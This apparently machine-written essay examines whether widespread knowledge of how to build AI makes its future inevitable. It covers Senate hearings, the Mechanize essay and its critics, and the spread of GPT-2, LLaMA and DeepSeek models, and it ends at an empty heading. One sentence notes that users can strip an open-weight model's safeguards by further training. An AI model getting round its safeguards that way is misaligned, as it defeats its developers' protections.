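# Can society still choose its technological future once the knowledge of how to build AI is widespread?

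## The two arguments and what each one claims

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely independently of human choice and shapes society. The idea is at least as old as Karl Marx, who linked the hand-mill to feudal lords and the steam-mill to industrial capitalists. Artificial intelligence has revived the debate over it. Researchers have published the methods for building language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and anyone with an internet connection can download many finished models. Some people conclude that no one can now control the course of AI. Others reply that knowing how to build something does not determine whether people build it, who builds it, when they do so, or what they use it for.

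Legislators act on these views. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach found that industry witnesses frequently presented AI as unavoidable and that senators took up the idea.

### The argument from irreversible knowledge

Set out in full, the case for inevitability has four steps:

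1. The methods for building AI are public.
2. Nobody can make the world unlearn what is public.
3. If something is possible and valuable, someone will build it.
4. So collective choice is empty: whatever a society decides, AI will come anyway.

Most people who argue this way state only part of the argument, though the company Mechanize has defended the conclusion at length in an essay. William Dally, a senior vice president at the chip designer Nvidia, stated steps 1 and 2 when he told senators, in testimony that Leach quotes, that "AI algorithms are widely published and available to all" and that the genie was already out of the bottle. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, stated step 3 in 2019 when he told the New York Times, "Technology happens because it is possible." *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) identifies this remark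 as a conscious paraphrase of the atomic physicist Robert Oppenheimer. David Vivancos, a contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays–Chapter 3*, asserts the conclusion outright, calling resistance to AI "an illusion of choice".

Steps 1 and 2 are mostly true. Companies keep many details of their newest systems secret, so step 1 fits the general methods better than the latest products. Still, no authority could recall papers that people have already copied around the world.

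Step 3 requires much more, because it is a claim about what people will do. Somebody must find the money, machines, staff and permission, and want the result enough to go ahead. Public knowledge guarantees none of this. Heilbroner (1967) recalled in *Do Machines Make History?* that Hero of Alexandria invented a steam engine long before anyone drove a mill with one. Interchangeable parts, which fit any machine of their type, came into use in France and then independently in England, but the system didn't take hold in either country for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and no guild tradition stood in the way.

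These cases show that steps 1 and 2 can hold while step 3 fails, so anyone who asserts step 3 needs separate evidence for it. They don't settle whether step 3 is true of AI. In Prospect's *An AI-enabled world isn't inevitable* (2025), a professor says people often jump from thinking a future full of AI is possible to thinking it is inevitable, without asking whether it is desirable.

Step 3 is also ambiguous. On a weak reading, someone will eventually build some version of any technology that is possible and valuable. That is plausible, but step 4 does not follow from it, because a society could still influence when the technology arrives, what form it takes and what it is used for. On a strong reading, the technology will arrive soon, in much the same form and at full scale, whatever any country does. Step 4 follows from this reading, but only because the two claims are nearly the same.

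The best argument for the strong reading is probably competition. A firm or an army that abstains from AI may lose ground to one that adopts it, and over time the adopters prevail, whatever anyone would have preferred. Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, rejects the inevitability argument as misleading but grants that this reasoning has "real purchase" in national security, where the United States fears falling behind China and Russia. Competition is a serious reason to doubt that restraint will last. But rivals race only while each has the means to race and expects the other to do so, and an arms-control agreement or a restriction on supplies can change either condition. Some of the pressure also comes from the belief itself, since people who expect AI to transform society have a reason to try to get there first, as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out.

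The same confusion of knowledge with rivalry appears in the hearings. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He attributed this to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. He did not cite published algorithms, and his own institution had the power to write the missing rules.

Repeated invention is another source of support. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked, "Given the boat and the steam engine, is not the steamboat inevitable?" They pointed to the many inventions that several people had made independently, which suggests that if one inventor holds back, another will step in. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, object that supposed duplicates often differ in important ways on closer inspection. If they are right, the record of repeated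 invention supports the weak reading of step 3 but does little to support the strong one.

### The reply, and some terms it needs

Critics of the argument point to the decisions that lie between a published method and a changed society. Investors and governments decide whether to fund a system. Developers decide whether to train it, provided that suppliers sell them chips and a utility connects their data centre to the grid, and then whether to release it and to whom. Legislatures, regulators and courts decide whether to permit its use. Schools, hospitals, firms and private people decide whether to use it. Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, complains that determinism glosses over these human decisions and makes change seem inevitable when it is a choice.

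Sourdough baking illustrates the terms. The recipe is explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, like a paper, a formula or code. The baker's feel for when the dough is ready is tacit knowledge, a skill that people learn through practice and from each other and cannot fully write down. The starter, the live culture that makes the dough rise, is like a model's weights, the numbers the model has learned in training. Raising a good starter takes patience, but anyone who gets a spoonful can keep it going, bake with it and pass some on. Similarly, anyone who has a model's weights can run the model without knowing how to train one. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Deployment means putting a finished system into use, as when a bakery puts its loaves on sale. Adoption is the decision of people, firms and institutions to use what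 is available, as when a customer buys a loaf or a school adds the bread to its menu.

The comparison fails on cost, because flour is cheap while the largest AI models require huge clusters of specialised chips, along with land, permits, grid connections, and a huge amount of electricity and water. The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026) treats these physical needs as a source of leverage for the public.

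Tacit knowledge can be scarce even where explicit knowledge is plentiful. MacKenzie and Wajcman cite the V-2, the German ballistic missile on which the United States and the Soviet Union modelled their own after the Second World War. The Americans had captured missiles to study and most of the design team to consult. The Soviets painstakingly built replicas with help from some of the designers. MacKenzie and Wajcman argue that both countries needed a working example because no set of verbal rules captures everything engineers know. This limit also matters in the design of nuclear bombs. Open weights remove some of this obstacle, since people who have a finished model can run it with little of its makers' skill.

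The reply also has a weakness. A series of decisions restrains a technology only if someone says no, and some of the decisions are less open than they look. A company that switches a feature on by default has already made much of the decision to adopt it, and Paris (2026) observes in *People Have the Right to Refuse AI* that users find it difficult to turn AI off in email and search engines.

It also matters how many people have to agree. Keeping a system from existing anywhere requires every capable developer to abstain, while keeping it out of one classroom requires only one school to decline. Eisikovits gives an example of the easier kind. Smartphones had come to seem a fact of life, but school districts across the United States started to ban them after evidence emerged that they were harming teenagers' mental health. Manufacturers still knew how to make phones, and most adults kept using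 them. *Position* (2025), a paper on responsible AI research, attributes to determinists the belief that communities will eventually adopt a technology and that developers do not need their approval. The bans count against that belief, although they changed adoption in only one setting.

### What makes a choice meaningful

Many decisions change little, so the reply cannot succeed just by showing that decisions exist. A meaningful choice has to pass three tests.

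For society to have a choice, its options must lead to outcomes that differ in a way that matters. Altman told the senators that OpenAI could either give people and institutions time to come to grips with the technology, or build a very powerful system in secret and drop it on the world all at once. Leach calls this a false dichotomy. The two futures do differ, perhaps greatly, and a choice of timing can be worth having. But OpenAI builds the system in both, so choosing between them doesn't let citizens question whether it should.

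The people affected must also have some say. In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Daly (2026) distinguishes freedom from influence. She could choose which stories to read on a screen without knowing why they had appeared there. She also cites Stanford University's finding that industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, so companies largely decide what to train and release. If a few executives cancelled a dangerous model, the outcome might be very different, but it would be odd to say that society had chosen it.

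Finally, the choice must survive defection, meaning it must still achieve its purpose when others refuse to join. A school's phone ban easily meets this condition, because its pupils can benefit even if the next district allows phones. A pause by a single AI developer may fail, because a rival can take its place. How badly it fails depends on how far behind the rival is and whether anyone controls a chokepoint, a necessary input that few suppliers provide.

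A society also has several things it might choose, and they differ in how much cooperation they demand:

- Never. Senator Bernie Sanders, The Progressive reports, has called for a treaty to prevent uncontrollable superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human beings and escapes their control.
- Later. The Progressive's contributors themselves want a moratorium, a halt until conditions are met. It would cover new facilities and computing capacity for training the largest models at the frontier (the most capable at a given date), and would last until enforceable standards are in place.
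- Differently. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that designers, whether they mean to or not, open some social options and close others. A society can therefore accept a technology and still contest its design.
- Only for some uses. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked senators for "precision regulation", with rules for deployment in specific cases and none for the technology itself.

The fact that knowledge can't be undone is a strong objection to a decision never to build AI, because that decision would have to hold everywhere and permanently. It is a much weaker objection to a two-year delay or to one country's ban on one use. Although Vivancos calls choice an illusion, he warns that people who hesitate will lose the chance to shape how AI is accepted, which makes sense only if somebody can shape it.

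### Hard and soft determinism

Hard determinism is the view that a technology is enough by itself to produce a particular kind of society. Soft determinism is the view that technology has a strong influence alongside politics, economics and culture. MacKenzie and Wajcman illustrate the difference with the historian Lynn White's account of the stirrup. The stirrup held a rider firmly on his horse, which made mounted shock combat possible. This way of fighting was expensive, and White argued that feudal society arose to support the warriors who practised it. But the stirrup did not lead to feudalism in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. Where feudalism did arise, other conditions helped, including a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth.

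MacKenzie and Wajcman also divide determinism into a theory of society and a theory of technology. They think the first, that technology affects how people live together, is partly right. They reject the second, that technical change comes from outside society and follows its own logic. In their view, this mistake encourages people to think about adapting to technology and forget about shaping it. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds that habit in the spread of AI through healthcare, policing and finance, where institutions deploy it with little democratic oversight, as if no political choice were involved. Eisikovits adds that AI companies have an obvious interest in seeming inevitable because they depend on adoption. That interest is a reason to check their claims, though the companies may still be right.

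Heilbroner was more sympathetic to determinism. He thought that productive technology follows a roughly fixed sequence, with the steam-mill coming after the hand-mill and nuclear power after electricity. He cited simultaneous discoveries, the scarcity of sudden leaps and the success of broad predictions as evidence, but said that these fell short of proof. He confined the claim to societies "interested in originating and applying such a technology", so the sequence does not determine whether a society decides to apply it. He recommended soft determinism about technology's social effects.

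His explanation of why technology feels autonomous is directly relevant to AI. He argued that under capitalism, market considerations largely govern which improvements people make and how those improvements spread, so technical change reaches the public as an impersonal force. He expected determinism to remain a problem until societies had far more public control over technology than they did in 1967. On this account, determinism describes a period when the means of control are weak, and it could become less true if people built stronger ones. History before the market economy fits this account. *No True Scotland* collects surprising differences between the technologies of premodern societies as evidence that more paths were viable than people naively assume, though it allows for doubt about how far these cases apply to the modern world.

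### The problem of timing

Even a society with strong institutions has to know when to use them. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, control is easy, but nobody can foresee the effects well enough to know what needs controlling. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. Winner wrote the same year, in a passage Leach quotes, that "the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" a society introduces a technique. After that, equipment, investment and habit fix the early choices in place.

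Collingridge's dilemma differs from the argument from irreversible knowledge because entrenchment comes from use, and a method can be public for years before many people depend on it. Entrenchment is also a matter of degree, as the school phone bans suggest. On this view, people's choices narrow over time but don't disappear, and people have the most choice when they know least about what they are choosing. A delay can help if they use it to learn about effects before habits and investments make the technology hard to change. If they learn nothing, they bear the drawbacks of waiting and still face the same dilemma.

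How much room for choice remains is therefore a question of fact, and the answer may vary from one technology to another. Five questions bring out the facts that matter in any given case:

1. What did people know how to do, and which people knew it?
2. What else did they need, whether materials, machines, money or tacit skill?
3. Who chose, and did the people affected have a say?
4. Did the choice hold when others chose differently, and for how long?
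5. What did the choice cost, including the benefits that people gave up?

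## An essay that says the future of AI is already written

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) claim that people will end up with "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and by much the same route, whatever anyone chooses now. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Their argument goes further than the argument from irreversible knowledge, because they think that even if AI companies kept every method secret, rivals would find the methods themselves.

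They picture humanity as a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the bottom. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. People discover technologies and do not choose them. Each technology depends on earlier ones, in what players of strategy games call a tech tree, so nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses.
2. Physical limits and economic incentives settle the course of development. When a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages, attempts to prevent it fail.
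3. AI that fully replaces human workers offers such advantages, so somebody will build it.

The essay also says that full automation would be good and that people should speed it up. A society that was bound to discover electricity might still be able to choose whether to replace its teachers with machines, so showing that a technology will be discovered isn't enough to show that it will replace workers.

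### Inventions that several people made

Barnett and colleagues point to cases where people invented the same thing at about the same time, which they take as signs that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out the same way to smelt aluminium with an electric current. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that scientific discoveries were normally made by several people independently and that those made only once needed explaining.

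Ogburn and Thomas gathered the classic evidence in 1922, with a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, quotes a passage about six men who each claimed to have applied electricity to the railway without help from the others. Allport's review *Social Change* (1924) summarises Ogburn's explanation, which was that inventors draw their materials and concepts from their culture. Once a country has railways and electric motors, many engineers can think of combining them.

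This is good evidence that many inventions do not depend on one inventor. If Bell had fallen ill in 1876, Gray would probably have invented the telephone. Similarly, a single AI researcher who declines to pursue an idea probably won't delay it for long.

But the list contains only inventions that somebody made, so we can't tell from it how many possible inventions never arrived or came centuries late. The rival inventors also usually lived in similar societies. Hall and Héroult could draw on the same chemistry, and both worked in industrial economies with a use for cheap aluminium. We can learn from their case what may happen when two societies already want the same thing, but little about a society that doesn't want it. The double invention of the telephone also didn't settle how people would use it or who would control it. Private companies ran most of the American network, while many European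 governments ran theirs through the post office.

Barnett and colleagues offer one example from AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a GPT-4-level model first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only about two years later.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, whose company Workshop Labs builds AI for individual users, reads the same history as a series of decisions. He notes that Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, though publishing was not the most profitable choice. Donors who expected no return paid for OpenAI's early work. OpenAI then released ChatGPT although, by his account, most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. He cannot prove that figure, and the record of repeated invention suggests that somebody else would have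 found similar methods. Still, even a five-year difference would matter a lot to a legislature that needs time to write rules.

### Societies without contact

Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities in grids around public squares, used currency and the number zero, and lived under a monarch with a nobility, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They draw a parallel with the eye, which evolved separately in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as the octopus but has much the same design in both.

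The Aztec comparison is stronger evidence than the patent records because Aztec and Spanish builders had no textbooks in common. But there are very few such independent cases. The peoples of Europe, Asia and North Africa had traded with and copied from each other for millennia, and Spain's zero came from India through Arabic mathematics. The two hemispheres therefore provide something close to a single comparison. How similar the societies seem also depends on the level of detail, because "a hierarchy with an army" describes societies that differed in almost everything else.

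Drago's best counterexample is the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels, even though they had roads, including a Maya causeway more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed barrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry packs, never to pull carts. His reply weakens the explanation but doesn't refute it, because a pack may still work better than a cart on a mountain path, even if a llama can pull one.

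Either explanation of the wheel counts against strong determinism. If people lacked the right animals, they had the knowledge but not everything else they needed, and if they could have used carts but didn't, they had other priorities. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations share, but those civilisations shared only the idea of the wheel, not its use.

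Drago adds that Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody matched its complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for almost two thousand years. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states of their own. All these things often spread by conquest or trade, so even if they eventually reached everywhere, as a determinist can answer, that is no evidence that every place would have invented them.

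### When people tried to say no

Technologies that people have restrained are a challenge to step 2. Barnett and colleagues say that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and dams do the same job at a similar price. They think a better test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which several countries built and stockpiled despite international efforts to restrain them (though most countries never have). They also give three examples of failed control. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a back door for the government, but the policy collapsed within five years.

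None of these three cases was an attempt by everyone involved to do without a technology. Britain kept using its machines and the US government kept using encryption, while each tried to keep them from others. The Catholic monarchs wanted presses they could control. The books, drawings and software that escaped were also easy to carry. These examples suggest that knowledge is hard to contain, but they are weaker evidence about technologies that need rare materials or enormous factories.

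Human cloning is closer to a technology that societies have refused together, and Barnett and colleagues accept that it looks like a genuine counterexample. They reply that cloning would take many decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

That answer is reasonable, but it changes the claim. Drago points out that the essay begins by claiming that technologies in general appear almost spontaneously once their prerequisites are in place, and ends by claiming this only of those that confer a decisive advantage. He calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable. A technology's advantage can always be judged decisive if the technology arrives and too small if people leave it alone.

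The charge is partly right. Someone could test the narrower claim by estimating a technology's advantage in advance and then watching what happened. Barnett and colleagues propose no such measure, and they don't say how long the world would have to abstain from cloning before they would count it as evidence against their claim. They also concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology, so step 2 rules out only forgoing it permanently.

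### Two stronger theories

According to EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the more careful claim that humanity will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not stop. Roman concrete and the Mesoamerican wheel are consistent with this claim, because it does not specify when or in what order these capabilities will arrive.

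The conjecture settles little about the choices people face now, because "eventually" could mean 2040 or the year 3000. It is also about capabilities rather than their use, and a society that can automate its schools may decide to keep its teachers. It does conflict with the hope of banning one capability for ever while research continues on everything else. But it depends on research continuing, since a civilisation that destroyed itself or gave up research would never develop every possible capability.

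Bostrom is also one of the writers Drago credits with differential technological development, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others so that protection arrives before danger. The two ideas are compatible because, as Drago puts it, people don't need bigger arrows before they can build bigger shields, even if they will end up with both.

Bostrom's conjecture doesn't explain why reluctant societies would go along. The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered an explanation in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), which he called military-economic adaptationism. States and firms try out different technologies and ways of organising themselves. Those whose choices bring wealth and power outsell or conquer the others, who must copy them or decline. Even if each government chooses freely and none intends the result, the survivors will resemble each other after a few centuries,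 because competition has removed those that chose badly. Dafoe adds that choice and accident are easier to see in the history of one laboratory over ten years than in the history of a continent over five hundred, which can look almost mechanical. This difference in scale helps to explain why each side in the debate has so many good examples.

The historian Alex Roland rejects determinism even in war, where selection should be strongest. Jedlička (2026) recounts in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Roland compares a technology to a door that people choose to open and then choose whether to walk through. A defender of Dafoe could accept that people make both choices and reply that armies that don't adopt the technology tend to lose.

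How far the selection argument reaches depends on how severely competition harms those who abstain. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts much of determinism and thinks that the way a society produces its goods largely shapes it. For example, rice needs shared irrigation while wheat suits family farms, and farming with hoes gives women more valuable work than farming with ploughs, which reward physical strength. Keller nevertheless points out that plenty of the world's water sits in lakes, clouds and glaciers, far above the valley floor. The Amish have similarly kept their way of life despite modern incentives to give it up. Under feudalism, Keller says, a stronger neighbour would have conquered a less efficient society. The Amish live inside a state that protects them, so their restraint lowers their income but doesn't threaten their existence. A country that fears invasion is less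 free to abstain than they are, while a firm is freer to abstain when the law also binds its competitors.

### From capable machines to the end of human work

For step 3, Barnett and colleagues imagine two ways to clean a room. A vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm helps a human cleaner, who still has to be there. A humanoid robot does the job alone, so a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms without any human workers. They think the same logic applies to almost every job, and that a nation that refuses AI will quickly fall behind.

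The example shows why firms would want full automation, but not that they will get it everywhere. The argument's key claim is that the creation of AI that replaces workers is inevitable because such AI "will likely be far more competitive". But if that advantage is only likely, the argument shows at most that such AI will likely be created. Even if it is built, whether firms use it for a job may depend on its price, the law and whether customers want a person.

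Drago wants AI that replaces workers to face competition from AI that makes them more productive, and he uses renewable energy as his example. Governments and investors paid for solar power while it was still uneconomic. As manufacturers made more panels, they learned to make them cheaply, and solar became competitive. He expects people who fear for their jobs to be an enormous market for tools that keep them employable. But he warns that this market could vanish if automation comes first and takes away their income, so the order of development would be very important.

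Renewable energy is a good example of deliberate steering, but it is an imperfect comparison for AI. A kilowatt-hour from a solar panel does the same work as one from a coal plant, while it is uncertain whether a person with an AI assistant can match the cost and quality of an AI working alone. The answer may vary from job to job. Drago admits that he can't guarantee success.

Even if full automation were certain, it would not follow that people should hurry it along. *The inevitability fetish*, a Substack essay, separates three claims that enthusiasts treat as one: that people cannot stop AI, that they should not stop it, and that they should speed it up. Death, for example, is inevitable, but most people still try to postpone it.

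Barnett and colleagues also argue for haste because they expect automation to bring medical cures and abundance. Drago counters with an earlier article in which Barnett guessed that human wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize has since argued that redistribution, investments and charity would support people without wages. Keller also worries about haste, because faster development gives society less time to prepare, but considers what delay would lose too, such as the lives that self-driving cars could save.

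Both sides have a financial interest in the argument. The Mechanize essay ends with the question "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?" and an announcement that the company is hiring engineers. Drago argues that Mechanize needs recruits to believe its path is certain, but his own company sells the alternative he recommends. Mechanize's financial interest also doesn't change the fact that Hall and Héroult smelted aluminium.

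He also argues that people who truly believed a future was inevitable would not need to work for it, and he mocks Marx for writing a pamphlet to bring about a supposedly inevitable revolution. This argument is less convincing, because someone can believe that something is certain to happen and still want it sooner, or want to be the one who profits. But Barnett and colleagues can give this reply only if they grant that the timing is open.

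### Small causes and the long run

One critic on the forum LessWrong objected to the essay on different grounds, arguing that a few people and moments have far more influence than the rest, so small differences change the course of history. A common example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm, and who may have prevented a nuclear war.

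A colleague of this critic, who writes as senyakk, disagreed in *Human agency at stake*, arguing that technologies meet lasting human needs and therefore converge, however long the detours. Movable type transformed Europe, with its short alphabet, but had limited reach in China, where printers needed thousands of characters. Digital type now handles both scripts easily. Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, but almost two centuries passed before anyone used one in combat, because the supporting industry did not exist. senyakk concludes that automation is coming but that the distribution of its benefits remains open, and blames unequal ownership for most people's lack of control.

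senyakk has the better of the argument about destinations. Petrov's decision affected whether there would be an advanced civilisation at all, and it tells us little about whether surviving civilisations would invent different things. But the submarine also shows how much the word "eventually" can hide, since several generations lived and died during that detour.

Keller explains why it matters how a change happens, even when the change is inevitable. In Keller's view, Britain was always going to lose its large colonies. Canada and Australia gained their independence slowly and peacefully, while India's came with millions of people displaced and hundreds of thousands dead. Although all three countries ended up governing themselves, nobody would call those outcomes equivalent.

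Past failures to steer technology may also be a poor guide to the future. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, accepts that humanity is not very coordinated currently but objects that Barnett and colleagues treat this as permanent. He sees a trend towards a civilisation that acts more intentionally. That trend is open to dispute, but his objection holds as long as change is possible, because a species that learned to coordinate could make choices that its ancestors could not.

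### Belief as a cause

Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote on multiple discovery, also described the self-fulfilling prophecy. Jedlička gives the standard example of a bank that fails, even though its finances were sound, because enough customers believed it was about to fail and withdrew their money.

*Making AI Inevitable* applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at many kinds of task. It traces the idea to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that the rewards of superhuman machines were so great that people would do anything to build them first. The paper concludes that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was.

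A company that expects huge profits from AI has a reason to build it. If it also believes that a rival will build it anyway, it loses its main reason to hold back. This effect has limits, since belief can't make an impossible machine work. *Making AI Inevitable* is a study of ideas, and it doesn't estimate how much of the race comes from belief in inevitability and how much from the hope of profit. Jedlička adds that predictions can provoke opposition. People who expect AI to take their jobs may organise against it, which would make the prediction less likely to come true.

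Leach studied about 15 hours of testimony from the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024 because lawmakers who think AI is unstoppable have less reason to try to stop it. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, marked statements of one to six lines, and grouped them into themes. Besides inevitability, the themes that stood out were that AI promises tremendous benefits and that American companies must build it to uphold American values.

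Leach also noticed that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable, yet warned senators that heavy regulation would stifle it. The two claims are compatible if the witnesses meant that regulation would hold back American companies while foreign ones carried on, and several did appeal to the American lead or warn against Chinese methods. But on that reading they were predicting who would build AI, and gave no reason to think that its course was beyond anyone's control.

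The study is good evidence that talk of inevitability was common in the hearing room, but weaker evidence of where senators got the idea. Leach says that the logic of inevitability directly affected how senators saw their role as regulators, but transcripts can establish only that senators and witnesses spoke alike. In the most striking match, Senator Cory Booker told the first hearing that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Dally of Nvidia did not use the image until the third hearing, so Booker did not get it from Dally's testimony. Both may simply have used a familiar phrase.

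Leach picked out representative passages and did not report how often each theme occurred. The industry's share of the witnesses is also unclear, because Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants in one place but gives a total of 21 witnesses in another. Senators heard from more than one side, since Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who testified at the second hearing, had signed the 2023 public letter asking AI developers to pause. To show that the industry changed senators' minds, a researcher would need to know what senators believed before the testimony and whether their votes changed afterwards.

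## How the knowledge of language models spread, from GPT-2 to today's open models

The argument from irreversible knowledge begins with the claim that the methods for building AI are public. But producing a large language model also requires text to train it on, engineers who can make the training work, and a great deal of computing power. The result is a set of weights. These five things have spread to very different degrees.

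### Who has what

The general method for building language models is public, and nobody could withdraw it. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and universities now teach it to undergraduates. The newest refinements stay inside the leading companies until someone leaks them, others reinvent them, or employees who know them move to another employer. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023.

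Training data is partly public. Anyone with enough storage can collect text from the web, but developers put a lot of work into selecting and cleaning it and rarely explain how. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. A Swiss public consortium did release a national model with its data and training code. Website owners can refuse to let developers collect their text in future, but that doesn't remove the copies developers already have.

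Engineering skill is scarcer than the published method because much of it is hard to write down. Training a model on thousands of chips at once is difficult, and people mostly learn it at companies that already do it. Still, quite a few companies now have this skill. Ten leading Chinese developers launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a Nikkei count cited by NDTV. Governments cannot erase what engineers know, but they can influence where engineers work.

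Computing power is the most concentrated of the resources needed to build AI. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research institute Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a paper. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips, owners can switch them off, and governments already restrict their export.

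OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so they can monitor customers, fix faults and retire a model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these powers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open-weight models, stresses that nobody can recall such a model after release and that users can bypass its safeguards by training it further.

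### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, but at first OpenAI released only a version less than a tenth of that size. The company worried that people would use the full model to produce spam, fake news and impersonations, so it released larger versions in stages and watched for misuse.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had built a replica of GPT-2, then decided against releasing it after discussing the risks with people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica. They had adapted public code, built a similar dataset from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen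 no strong evidence of misuse.

The effect of the delay is unclear. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or people may have used the nine months to prepare. But Leahy's restraint did not prevent a replica from appearing, because all anyone still needed was $50,000, and other people were willing to find it.

Meta lost control of its LLaMA models in 2023 because people could copy them without repeating the work of training them. Meta announced the models, which had up to 65 billion parameters, in February and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but more kept appearing. Within weeks, programmers had the smallest model running on laptops, and a team at Stanford University had turned it into a passable chatbot, Alpaca, for less than $600.

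The leak gave people a finished model but not the means to make its successor. Although the restriction on LLaMA had failed within days, Meta could still choose whether to release the next model. In July 2023, as Pilz and colleagues note, it released the parameters of Llama 2 for research and commercial use.

Open models took longer to match GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* tracks scores on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks and finds that more than a year passed before Meta's Llama-3-405B did so.

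The Chinese company DeepSeek then shortened the wait. In December 2024 it released the weights of a model called V3 and reported that training had taken 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour), or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. Many investors concluded that advanced AI had become cheap, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a single day.

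DeepSeek had made clear that the $5.6 million covered only V3's training run. The figure left out earlier research and experiments, salaries, and the cost of buying chips and building a data centre. It also left out the further training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. Epoch AI reports that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so a newcomer who budgeted $5.6 million to produce a model like V3 would run out of money long before the final training run.

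The reduction in computation was still impressive. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or arithmetic operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch AI also says that many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

R1 also arrived only four months after OpenAI's preview of o1, though it hadn't quite caught up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put R1 about 12 points behind on a composite of tests. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after the preview.

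Executives and students made all these release decisions. The people the models would affect had no formal say in any of them, including the decisions to withhold models.

### What anyone can download at the end of 2026

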